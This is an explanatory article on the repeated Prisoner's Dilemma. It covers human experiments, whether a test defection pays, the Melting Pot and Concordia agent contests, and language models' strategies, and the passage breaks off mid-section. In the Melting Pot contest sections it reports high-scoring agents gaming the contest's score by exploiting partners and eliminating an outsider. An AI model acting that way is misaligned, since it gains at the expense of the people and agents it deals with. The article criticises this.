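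"Envious" is a misleading word for a player who takes 5 points from a partner that tolerates it, because the player gains points whether or not it cares about the partner's score. The rules that were best at outscoring their partners did poorly. In the tournament that Harper and colleagues ran, the unconditional defector beat about 162 of its 175 opponents but still missed the top 15 by points, while the leading rules beat at most 60. Axelrod's advice against envy therefore stands in the sense he gave it. The newer results do undermine his advice against exploiting anyone, although the most successful rules still waited for the other program to defect first.

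Glynatsi and colleagues also advise players to adapt to the other programs. In most types of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average program. Tit-for-tat comes close to matching that average because it copies each partner, which may help explain its early success. The advice is hard to follow in a single match with a stranger, because the player doesn't know how often the average program cooperates.

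### Programs are not a sample of strangers

All these correlations come from one library, so they may reflect what its more than 50 contributors chose to write. The library contains famous rules, past winners, several versions of generous tit-for-tat with different settings, and rules named after the mathematical constants π and e. Drawing thousands of random fields from the library shows which results depend on the particular rules drawn, but it can't correct for which rules the library contains. A library usually lists each rule once, however common the behaviour is among real partners.

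Some findings recur across fields of programs that researchers assembled in quite different ways. Successful rules retaliate, cooperate with rules that cooperate, and don't try to win every match. Unconditional defection does badly when enough partners retaliate. The exact amount of forgiveness that works best, the value of an opening defection and the ranking of the top rules change with the field.

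Even the recurring findings hold only when enough partners respond to what the player does. Suppose that every partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player, and that matches last 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat scores 600 against both. An unconditional defector scores 1,000 against the cooperator and 204 against tit-for-tat, so it does better on average when more than about half of the partners are unconditional cooperators. A player cannot learn from any collection of programs whether the share of unconditional cooperators among the strangers it will meet is above or below that threshold.

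## What people play against strangers

Researchers can estimate how common each kind of partner is by paying volunteers to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with strangers. In a typical experiment, a dozen or more students sit at computers, which pair them at random and give the two moves neutral names. After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability δ, so the players don't know when it will end. When it does, they start again with new anonymous partners, often dozens of times in a session. The researchers convert the players' points to money.

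Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. They found that people need practice before δ matters much to them. Their estimates imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 raises the opening-round cooperation rate from 49% to 62% in a person's first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

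Experienced players respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts. In the seventh match, 49% of people cooperated in the first round of games where grim trigger can sustain cooperation, compared with 14% in games where it can't. So about half defected in that round even when cooperation was an equilibrium.

A better predictor of cooperation is the threshold from earlier, which is how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger for it to beat unconditional defection. At the usual payoffs, the threshold rises from 1 in 17 at δ = 0.9 to 1 in 5 at δ = 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where the threshold was low, which suggests that people worry about meeting a defector.

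People also apply what they learn from one stranger to the next. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match with cooperation if their partner in the previous match had done so, even though the new partner was usually somebody else.

### Working out a strategy from moves

Players who never defect first behave alike until their partner defects, so a single match is often not enough to identify their strategy. But each person plays many matches. If someone cooperates throughout nine matches, then meets a defector in the tenth and never cooperates with them again, grim trigger fits all ten matches, while unconditional cooperation fits only the first nine.

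To estimate which strategies people use, Dal Bó and Fréchette start with a list of candidates and assume that each person uses one of them in every match, with occasional mistakes. They then find the share of people using each strategy and the error rate that make the observed moves most likely. The method worked well on simulated data, but its results depend on the list. If a common strategy is missing, most of its share goes to the listed strategy most like it.

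Researchers can instead ask people for their strategies. In a study of 672 people, published in 2019, Dal Bó and Fréchette first let them play normally, then asked them to specify a complete plan. For a while the computer only recommended the plan's moves, and players could ignore the advice or revise the plan. After that the computer played the plans by itself. The plans broadly agreed with the strategies that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from the same people's moves, which eases the concern that asking for a plan makes people think differently about the game.

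The table gives the share of people who chose each of the five main strategies. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move. The first column shows temptation, calculated as (T − R)/(R − P), which is the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the loss from moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it is 1.

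| Temptation | δ | Unconditional defector | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperator | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57 | 0.5 | 53% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 2.57 | 0.75 | 47% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 19% |
| 2.57 | 0.9 | 14% | 7% | 17% | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| 2.57 | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 36% | 19% | 3% | 14% |
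| 0.09 | 0.75 | 12% | 0% | 35% | 30% | 8% | 15% |

Unconditional defectors become less common as the future matters more or the temptation to defect shrinks, except that their share rises between the 0.9 row and the 0.95 row, which covers only 36 people. Unconditional cooperators never make up more than 8%.

Romero and Rosokha (2023) let 124 people choose a probability of cooperating after each outcome, with δ = 0.95 and the stronger temptation. About 39% of the plans resembled tit-for-tat, 19% grim trigger, 17% suspicious tit-for-tat and 12% unconditional defection. The remaining 13% were close to random. They found no group of unconditional cooperators.

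### Five groups of players

Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, grouped people by how they played instead of starting from a list of strategies. They described each of 1,734 people from Dal Bó and Fréchette's data by five numbers: how often the person cooperated in the first round, and how often after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A standard algorithm then sorted people with similar numbers into groups. Five groups fitted the data well, and each resembled a familiar strategy.

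| Closest strategy | Share of people | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 29% | 7% | 18% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 85% | 98% | 29% | 75% | 6% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 74% | 96% | 26% | 16% | 7% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 20% | 22% | 95% | 39% | 52% | 7% |
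| Unconditional cooperator | 5% | 80% | 94% | 61% | 56% | 61% |

The last five columns give the group's rate of cooperation. People in the tit-for-tat group forgive 29% of their partners' defections, close to the 1/3 that generous tit-for-tat forgives in a very long game. People in the grim group sometimes cooperate again after a defection, which grim trigger never does. Even the unconditional cooperators cooperate only 61% of the time after a partner exploits them.

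These shares are averages over 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, and they vary widely across those combinations. When the threshold for a grim partner is close to zero, about 40% of people are in the tit-for-tat group, and the grim and unconditionally cooperative groups have 20–25% each. When the threshold is close to one, about 70% are unconditional defectors and 20% play something like suspicious tit-for-tat.

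Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) analyzed the same data and concluded instead that everyone except the unconditional defectors plays "semi-grim", which means cooperating after mutual cooperation, defecting after mutual defection, and cooperating about 35% of the time after only one player defected, whichever player it was. Heller and Tubul think this pattern comes from averaging over different kinds of people. Tit-for-tat players readily cooperate after defecting alone, but habitual defectors are in that position far more often and bring the average down. Heller and Tubul's five groups also fit the data slightly better than Backhaus and Breitmoser's three types. The disagreement matters little to a player considering a test defection, because the semi-grim account has no unconditional cooperators.

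Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that gender, patience, altruism, attitude to risk or training in economics affects cooperation when cooperation is an equilibrium, so knowing these traits probably wouldn't help a player guess a stranger's group. A person's first move in a session is more informative. People who cooperated on that move were about 29 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in later matches.

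### When moves go wrong

People are much more forgiving when they know that a defection may be an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play at δ = 7/8. In most treatments the computer reversed one move in eight. It told players when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

The game was the donation game, with a benefit of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost. Players cooperated in 49–61% of rounds when the benefit was large enough for a cooperative equilibrium, and in 32% when it wasn't. At the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate. Overall cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% with one error in sixteen moves, but it fell to 59% with one error in eight.

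Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency (not retaliating at once) from forgiveness (returning to cooperation after retaliating). The table compares several experiments without noise to their noisy games that had a cooperative equilibrium.

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated immediately after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperation in the round after a breakdown | 18–33% | 6–28% |
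| Used a strategy that looks back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

Noise affected leniency far more than forgiveness. The most common cooperative strategies were tit for two tats, a version of it that retaliates twice, and grim triggers that wait for a second or third defection. Tit-for-tat was rare, and hardly anyone played win-stay, lose-shift. Lenient strategies also earned well. In a follow-up survey and a separate sharing task, Fudenberg and colleagues found that strategic reasons explained leniency and forgiveness better than concern for the partner did. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one successful later replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

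According to the estimates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, 67% of people in the noisy games with a cooperative equilibrium used lenient or forgiving strategies more complicated than tit-for-tat, 14% always defected, 7% played tit-for-tat, 5% played ordinary grim trigger and 2% always cooperated. In two other experiments where players had imperfect information about each other's moves, an estimated 12% and 20% always cooperated.

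A test defection would therefore carry little risk in Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, but the tester would learn very little from it. If 63% of partners tolerate a first defection and only 2% always cooperate, a partner who tolerates it has about a 3% chance of being an unconditional cooperator. A tester who assumes that a tolerant partner will always cooperate, and so keeps defecting, will soon set off the delayed punishments. Deliberate tests are also less necessary, because when one move in eight is an error, a player who always means to cooperate will sometimes defect by accident and can watch what the partner does next.

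### What people believe about their partners

A person's choice of strategy should depend on what they expect their partner to do. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked 302 people what they expected. Half of the sessions used matches of exactly eight rounds, and the other half used δ = 7/8, so those matches averaged eight rounds. After four ordinary matches, players also stated in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus.

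The answers were fairly accurate on average. Over the first eight rounds of the games with an uncertain end, average beliefs came within two percentage points of the actual rate of cooperation. People also understood the difference between the two games. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in the eighth above 95% when the end was uncertain, and below 60% when they knew the eighth round was the last.

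Participants' predictions were less accurate at the two moments that matter most with a stranger. In the first round of the games with an uncertain end, they underestimated cooperation by 11 percentage points, even late in the session. After they had cooperated and their partner had defected, only 29% of their predictions fell in the right third of the scale, compared with 79% when they had defected and their partner had cooperated.

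Aoyagi and colleagues inferred people's beliefs about strategies from their round-by-round predictions. They first estimated which strategy each person used, then which mix of partners' strategies would best explain that person's predictions. People broadly anticipated the right kinds of strategies but tended to underestimate how many partners used the less cooperative ones. Their beliefs also differed, and the differences persisted with experience. Most people had chosen a strategy that was the best available, or close to it, given their own beliefs. In the games with an uncertain end, 94% of those who thought their partner would probably cooperate in the first round did so themselves, compared with 39% of those who thought it unlikely.

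Unconditional defectors in these experiments often expect to meet other defectors, rather than hoping to exploit cooperators. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that such beliefs survive because the events that would distinguish the common strategies rarely happen. This is an example, among real players, of the uncorrected prior problem from learning theory.

Beliefs don't explain everything, however. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played against robots they knew were using grim trigger. Aoyagi and colleagues report that these players still failed to choose best replies. When people have to guess, they seem to lean towards caution. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people tried to work out the strategy behind a record of moves, and when several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes.

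### Would a test defection pay?

One experiment in Heller and Tubul's data, with 114 people and δ = 0.75, used a game equivalent to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table combines the shares they found there with our own calculation of what the simple tester described earlier, which defects once and then exploits any partner that doesn't retaliate, would gain or lose. The comparison is with playing tit-for-tat from the start, and it treats each group as if its members followed the pure strategy. (The column headings in Heller and Tubul's table of separate experiments appear to be in the wrong order. The shares used here follow the only order that agrees with their overall totals.)

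| Partner | Share | Points gained by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2% | +6.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 38% | −0.25 |
| Grim trigger | 29% | −5.3 |
| Unconditional defector | 20% | −0.3 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 11% | −0.8 |

On average the test loses about 1.7 points, in a game where unbroken cooperation earns 12. Nearly all of the loss comes from grim players. A longer game wouldn't help, because it would take one unconditional cooperator to offset each grim player, and grim players are far more common. With the average shares over all 32 games, a test in a ten-round match would gain points on average only if about 24% of partners were unconditional cooperators, and the actual figure is 5%.

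The calculation also overstates the gain from testing, because it assumes that unconditional cooperators keep cooperating whatever the tester does. Against a partner who responds as Heller and Tubul's group does on average, a player earns about 3.4 points a round by always defecting and about 2.7 by always cooperating, so exploitation gains roughly 0.7 a round instead of 2. The grim group does sometimes return to cooperation, which helps the tester, but the chance is only 16% a round even if the tester keeps cooperating. The average wait is therefore about six rounds, and at δ = 0.75 most matches end sooner.

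The players' actual earnings show the same pattern. Heller and Tubul rescaled earnings so that the lowest earner in each experiment scored 0 and the highest 1. In the experiment with 114 people, the grim group averaged 0.46 and the tit-for-tat group 0.43. The suspicious tit-for-tat group, who usually opened with a defection and then reciprocated, averaged 0.33, and the unconditional defectors 0.21. People who open with a defection may differ in other ways too, so this comparison isn't a clean measure of how much a test lowers earnings.

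The verdict would change only if about half of the people in the same experiment's grim group were really unconditional cooperators. That mistake is possible, but most people in Heller and Tubul's data played long enough to show how they respond to a defection, and 68% experienced all four possible outcomes of a round. When someone never experienced an outcome, Heller and Tubul filled the gap with that person's average rate of cooperation. A grim player who had met only cooperators would therefore look like an unconditional cooperator, and this error makes testing look better than it is.

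The estimates are still far from precise. Two methods applied to the same 48 people, who played Fudenberg and colleagues' game without noise, give quite different results:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from a list of 20 strategies | 24% | 12% | 15% |
| Heller and Tubul's groups | 15% | 23% | 44% |

The two estimates differ partly because the list includes more lenient strategies, which Heller and Tubul have to place in one of their five groups. On either estimate, a test would have lost points. The payoffs in this experiment were 8, 6, 0 and −2, so a player gained 2 points a round by exploiting a cooperator and lost 6 a round when a partner stopped cooperating. It therefore took about three cooperators to make up for each grim player. If one had been enough, the first row would have favoured testing in a long game and the second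 would not.

A test would also have lost in the experiment that looks most favourable to testers. Heller and Tubul classify 39% of the 38 people who played at δ = 0.9 as unconditional cooperators and 21% as grim, but the gain from exploiting a cooperator there was only a third of the loss from ending cooperation. People seem to cooperate most freely in games where there is little to gain by exploiting them, so a player who finds many unconditional cooperators in such a game can't assume they would be as common if the temptation were larger.

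The players behind these figures were mostly students, playing anonymously for modest sums. The figures are a reasonable starting point for playing against other kinds of strangers, but the share of grim players is the first number to check, because estimates of it vary so much between methods and it matters most to whether a test is worthwhile.

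## How trained agents are tested with unfamiliar partners

AI agents that learn by playing each other may not play well with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of tests that Google DeepMind built to detect this problem. The set has more than 50 game-like environments and more than 250 test scenarios, most of them mixed-motive games.

Researchers may train their agents in an environment for as long as they like and by any method. They then test the agents, without training them further, with partners who took no part in the training. The score counts only the tested agents' rewards, not their partners'. It is the agents' average return, which is the reward they collect in an episode, averaged over the tested agents if there are several.

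The partners are trained agents too. For the more complicated ones, Agapiou and colleagues trained a neural network to pursue several simple goals and wrote a short script that switches between those goals. In an environment with a polluted river, for example, one such partner cleans only while others are cleaning.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a map

One of the environments is a two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Players walk around a map and collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection, rather than choosing C or D directly. The map is 23 squares by 15, according to the instructions for a language-model agent in *Hypothetical Minds* (2024). When one player fires a beam at the other, the game compares what they have collected and gives both a payoff. Both then leave the map for five time steps and start collecting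 again.

Each player begins with one resource of each colour, and the mix it holds sets its move. If a share x of the player's resources and a share y of the partner's are green, the player earns

1 + 4y − x − xy.

A player who collects five green resources holds six green and one red, so x = 6/7. Two such players earn 2.84 each instead of 3. If one player collects five green resources and the other collects five red, the first earns 0.59 and the second earns 4.16. Two players who both collect five red resources earn 1.41 each.

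An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100 steps. Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode, so they have plenty of time to benefit from a successful test or suffer from a failed one.

Players can't see each other's inventories, but they can sometimes watch which resources their partner collects. A player may therefore recognise a defector before losing anything to it. Watching a cooperator is less useful, because it doesn't show how the cooperator would respond to a defection.

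### Ten partners

The environment has ten test scenarios, each with a different kind of partner. The table gives the best play for someone who knows the partner's rule, and what Agapiou and colleagues advise for someone who doesn't.

| Partner | Best play if the player knows the rule | Advice if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates or always defects, drawn at random | Defect throughout | Play grim trigger; testing is possible but risky |
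| Always cooperates | Defect throughout | The same |
| Always defects | Defect throughout | Identify the partner, then defect, but consider whether punishment might change its behaviour |
| One-strike grim reciprocator | Cooperate throughout | Cooperate, and retaliate if the partner defects |
| Two-strikes grim reciprocator | Defect once, otherwise cooperate | The same as for one strike |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate throughout | Cooperate conditionally, but forgive |
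| Tit-for-tat with occasional extra defections | Cooperate throughout | The same, with more forgiveness |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Defect throughout | Play grim trigger or tit-for-tat |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Defect until the partner changes, then cooperate | Punish, then cooperate once the partner does so consistently |
| Defects until punished, then plays noisy tit-for-tat | The same | The same, with more generosity |

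Two entries in the middle column need explaining. Agapiou and colleagues call cooperation the best play against the two-strikes partner, although they acknowledge that a single defection would earn more. They don't give a best play against the partner who turns to defection, but in a parallel environment based on the game of Chicken, they recommend exploiting a similar partner until it switches, which suggests that its early cooperation is unconditional.

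The advice about the last two partners is hard to follow literally. A partner who has begun to play tit-for-tat copies the player's defections, so it won't cooperate consistently while the player is still punishing it. At some point the player has to cooperate first and risk another 0.

Their reason for not testing is clearest in the two-strikes scenario. This partner would not punish a single defection, but the player can't tell in advance whether it faces a two-strikes or a one-strike partner. If these were the only two possible partners in a 50-round game, the player would need to be at least 98% sure of facing the two-strikes partner before defecting once.

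The same argument is weaker when some partners always cooperate, because testing can then gain an agent as much as it risks losing. Agapiou and colleagues still advise caution there, because the partner might play grim trigger. Whether that advice is right depends on how common each type of partner is.

### Would a test pay against these ten?

In a long game at these payoffs, a test defection raises a player's expected score if unconditional cooperators are more common than grim players. If the player is equally likely to meet each of the ten partners, the two grim reciprocators make up 20%. One partner always cooperates and another does so half the time, which makes 15% unconditional cooperators. The player can also exploit one partner until it switches to defection. If the switch comes halfway through the game, this partner counts as half an unconditional cooperator, which raises the cooperators'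 share to 20%, equal to that of the grim players.

The table compares a tester with tit-for-tat over 50 rounds, assuming pure moves, no noise and a switch after round 25. The tester defects once, exploits any partner who doesn't retaliate, and otherwise returns to cooperation. The difference is treated as zero for the last two partners because both strategies have to punish them and then restore cooperation, so their scores are only a few points apart.

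| Partner | Points gained by testing |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates or always defects (equally likely) | +48.5 |
| Always cooperates | +98 |
| Always defects | −1 |
| One-strike grim reciprocator | −98 |
| Two-strikes grim reciprocator | −90 |
| Tit-for-tat, plain or noisy | −1 each |
| Turns to defection after round 25 | +49 |
| Defects until punished (two scenarios) | 0 each |

The average gain is less than half a point, in a game where unbroken cooperation earns 150. The test would lose about 2.6 points on average if the partner switched after round 10, and gain about 3.5 if the partner switched after round 40. The break-even point is round 23. It moves to round 31 if players collect five resources before each interaction, because the mixed moves reduce the gain from exploitation more than the loss from mutual defection.

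The choice of scenarios matters even more. The test would lose 8.5 points on average if the list had one more one-strike partner, and gain 9.3 if it had one more unconditional cooperator instead. Agapiou and colleagues wanted the scenarios to cover as many kinds of situation as possible, so weighting them equally doesn't estimate how common each kind of partner is. Equal weights are certainly more favorable to testers than the student experiments were, where grim players far outnumbered unconditional cooperators.

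Responding to the partner matters far more than testing it. Over the same 50 rounds, an agent that always cooperated would average 90 points against the ten partners, and one that always defected would average 92. A conditional cooperator that also got the last two partners to cooperate would average about 128. An agent could therefore do well on this test without ever working out whether to defect first.

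### What the score rewards

A player who exploits an unconditional cooperator for 50 rounds earns 250 points, and the partner earns none. If both cooperated, each would earn 150. Exploitation therefore scores higher for the player, even though the two players together earn 50 points less.

Agapiou and colleagues chose the agents' own return because it is easy to interpret and works in every environment. The total reward of all players would be useless in a purely competitive game, where it is always zero. They recommend other measures for deciding whether an agent is suitable for a practical use, including the partners' average return, which would show whether the agent gained by making them worse off. In the example above, the partner's return would fall from 150 to 0, revealing the exploitation. Another measure is how unequally rewards are distributed among the partners, which only makes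 sense when there are several.

The scores can also be hard to interpret. To compare scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best is usually an agent they trained directly against the partner used in the test, so it already knows what a stranger would have to find out. If the bottom of the scale is zero points, constant cooperation would score 0.6 against an unconditional cooperator and 1 against a one-strike grim reciprocator, while constant defection would score 1 against the cooperator and 0.36 against the reciprocator. No agent can score 1 against both, because no rule is best against every partner, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent played badly.

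Rescaling also makes testing less attractive. Testing gains an agent 98 points against an unconditional cooperator and loses it 98 against a grim reciprocator. On each partner's own scale, the gain is 0.39 and the loss is 0.65, so it would take five cooperators to make up for three grim partners. An agent's designer could reasonably decide differently about testing just because of how the organisers report the results.

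### The baseline agents

Agapiou and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms, ACB, V-MPO and OPRE, for a billion steps in each environment. They trained a selfish version of each, in which agents learned from their own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which agents shared their rewards. ACB did best on average over the whole suite, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. ACB had come last of the three in the suite's first version, from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Agapiou and colleagues think it improved mainly because they added a component that keeps rewards on a common scale, so the ranking may reflect engineering more than social skill.

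The selfish agents generally outscored the prosocial ones, but the Prisoner's Dilemma was among the exceptions. Sharing rewards removes the dilemma during training. Each player then gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 if only one defects and 1 for mutual defection, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Yet agents trained this way earned more for themselves than the selfish agents did when they met strangers. Constant cooperation wouldn't explain this, at least in the two-player version, where it does no better than constant defection. The prosocial agents may have learned some way of responding to defectors, or the selfish ones may have played inefficiently.

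The training may also have made the selfish agents too impatient. They discounted rewards by 1% per step, so with 20 to 40 steps between interactions, the next interaction counted about 0.67 to 0.82 times as much as the present one, whereas the test counts all interactions equally. Those weights are high enough to make cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner worthwhile, but 0.67 is only just enough. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune the algorithms carefully, and they present the results as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve.

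### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest based on four Melting Pot environments, including an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted more than 600 participants. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked 23 teams on 51 scenarios they had kept back. Eight teams beat the best baseline.

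The team that won the 2023 Melting Pot Contest wrote a separate set of rules for each environment instead of training its agents. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma preferred red resources, collected at least two of one colour and then interacted with the nearest available player. These rules don't depend on how a partner has behaved.

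Other teams made different choices:

- One team, called rookie, thought that k-strikes partners encouraged defection. It fixed each agent as a cooperator or a defector when the agent entered the map.
- MeltingTeam found that pure cooperation generally scored better than pure defection in the scenarios, so it rewarded its agents only for mutual cooperation.
- The team monkey_king wrote an agent that seeks cooperation until it has experienced five defections and then defects, which amounts to a five-strikes grim trigger.

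Defecting first is especially risky in the eight-player version. Once a grim reciprocator has suffered enough defections, it defects against everyone for the rest of the episode, so an agent that tests it by defecting can also end its cooperation with the agent's teammates. Three of the six public Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios contained grim reciprocators, and one of these mixed partners that tolerated different numbers of defections. The winner's preference for defection doesn't seem to have helped it in this game. When Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight submissions, the winner had the lowest estimate for the Prisoner's Dilemma, though all eight estimates were low.

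The winner came first overall because of its results in other environments. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams did very well in a few environments and very badly in others. They also found that teams with high returns often left their partners with low ones. In a game about claiming territory, for instance, two agents from the same team scored well by eliminating the only outsider and then dividing the land between them, even though the contest was meant to promote cooperation.

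The organisers hadn't expected hand-written rules to take advantage of the distinction between the tested agents and their partners. They think that ranking teams separately in each environment would have stopped a team from winning by doing well in only a few, and that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial play. Using several measures would address exploitation most directly, because a separate ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still reward an agent for fully exploiting an unconditional cooperator.

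In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what the contest had measured. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues estimated how likely each entry was to have each of seven of these abilities, and how well it did when a scenario required none of them. The high-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required none. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some of the leaders. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in situations that didn't reward cooperation.

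This is a serious criticism of the ranking, but the estimates are rough. An entry counts as good at reciprocity if it scores well in scenarios labelled "reciprocity", whether or not it reciprocated. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, and for several entries the labels predicted the scores poorly. The videos of agents eliminating outsiders are more direct evidence that the contest rewarded the wrong behaviour.

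### The Concordia contest

The organisers' next contest, held in late 2024, replaced the maps with written stories and the trained networks with language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens. In one of the five environments, contestants on a reality show play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, and can talk before each decision. The others involve choosing a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages.

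All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They could write only the code around it, such as code that managed its memory or prompted it with questions before it acted. This kept richer teams from winning by buying a better model.

Smith and colleagues still scored agents by their own returns, but tried to choose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding gains for both sides. This answers part of the criticism of the earlier contest, but some temptation to exploit partners remains. The partners included naive altruists as well as stubborn players and conditional cooperators, and Smith and colleagues say the scenarios offered several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

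The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. The lowest-scoring agents were characteristically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a task similar to dealing with a partner who defects until punished.

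In the final round, the top five agents from the main evaluation played each other and the rational agent. The results showed how much an agent's ranking can depend on its partners. The ratings below use the Elo system from chess, in which a higher number means better results against the other agents.

| Agent | Rating in the main evaluation | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
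| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

In the final, the leader of the main evaluation finished last, behind the baseline it had easily beaten, and the agent that had placed fourth won. The top five had scored close together in the main evaluation, so some reshuffling was likely. But three other ways of combining the final's results gave the same top three in the same order, which makes it less likely that the rating method caused the upset.

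Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which suggests they had fitted their code to familiar situations. The model, which had 9 billion parameters and dated from 2024, also sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response. It is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to how well a current model would cooperate with a stranger.

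## How language models play

Language models can play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a written description, without any training on it. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 defected for good after its partner defected once, much as grim trigger does. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 and found that they cooperated more than people overall and that some were unusually forgiving. The two studies disagree about forgiveness, and results from newer models haven't resolved the disagreement.

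### Asking about every situation

A match only shows how a model plays in the situations that arise. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked about each situation separately. In their prompt, they called the moves L and R, gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and said the interaction lasted "several rounds". They then described the outcome of the previous round and asked for a single letter, repeating each question 50 times with each model.

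The five models date from 2024 and 2025. All of them cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed in how they responded to a defection. The table gives their rates of cooperation.

| Model | First round | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0% | 2% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
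| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | Generous tit-for-tat |

The fourth column matters most to a player who defects once as a test and then goes back to cooperating. The model usually retaliates while the player cooperates, and the fourth column shows how likely the model is to cooperate again in the next round. Claude would do so at once, so the player would lose one point by testing, the same as against tit-for-tat. GPT-4o would never cooperate again, and the player from the earlier calculation would lose 18 points over ten rounds. Gemini would keep defecting for about 50 rounds on average if the player kept cooperating. After mutual defection, it cooperated 42% of the time.

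Four of the models don't defect first, so they would never discover that a partner cooperates unconditionally and could be exploited. Gemini opened with a defection in 9 of 50 trials, and its other answers imply that it would keep defecting against a partner who didn't retaliate. This pattern amounts to a test followed by exploitation, but it may not reflect a plan, since a model that answers the same question inconsistently would produce the same record.

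Pal and colleagues also tested whether a partner could gain by defecting against these rules. In an endless game, none of the five could be exploited. With a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama passed this test. Claude's rule narrowly failed because, as with win-stay, lose-shift, an unconditional defector earns slightly more against it than a steady cooperator does.

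### Ten rounds with a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, of which the newest were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts used neutral letters for the moves, showed the full history and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

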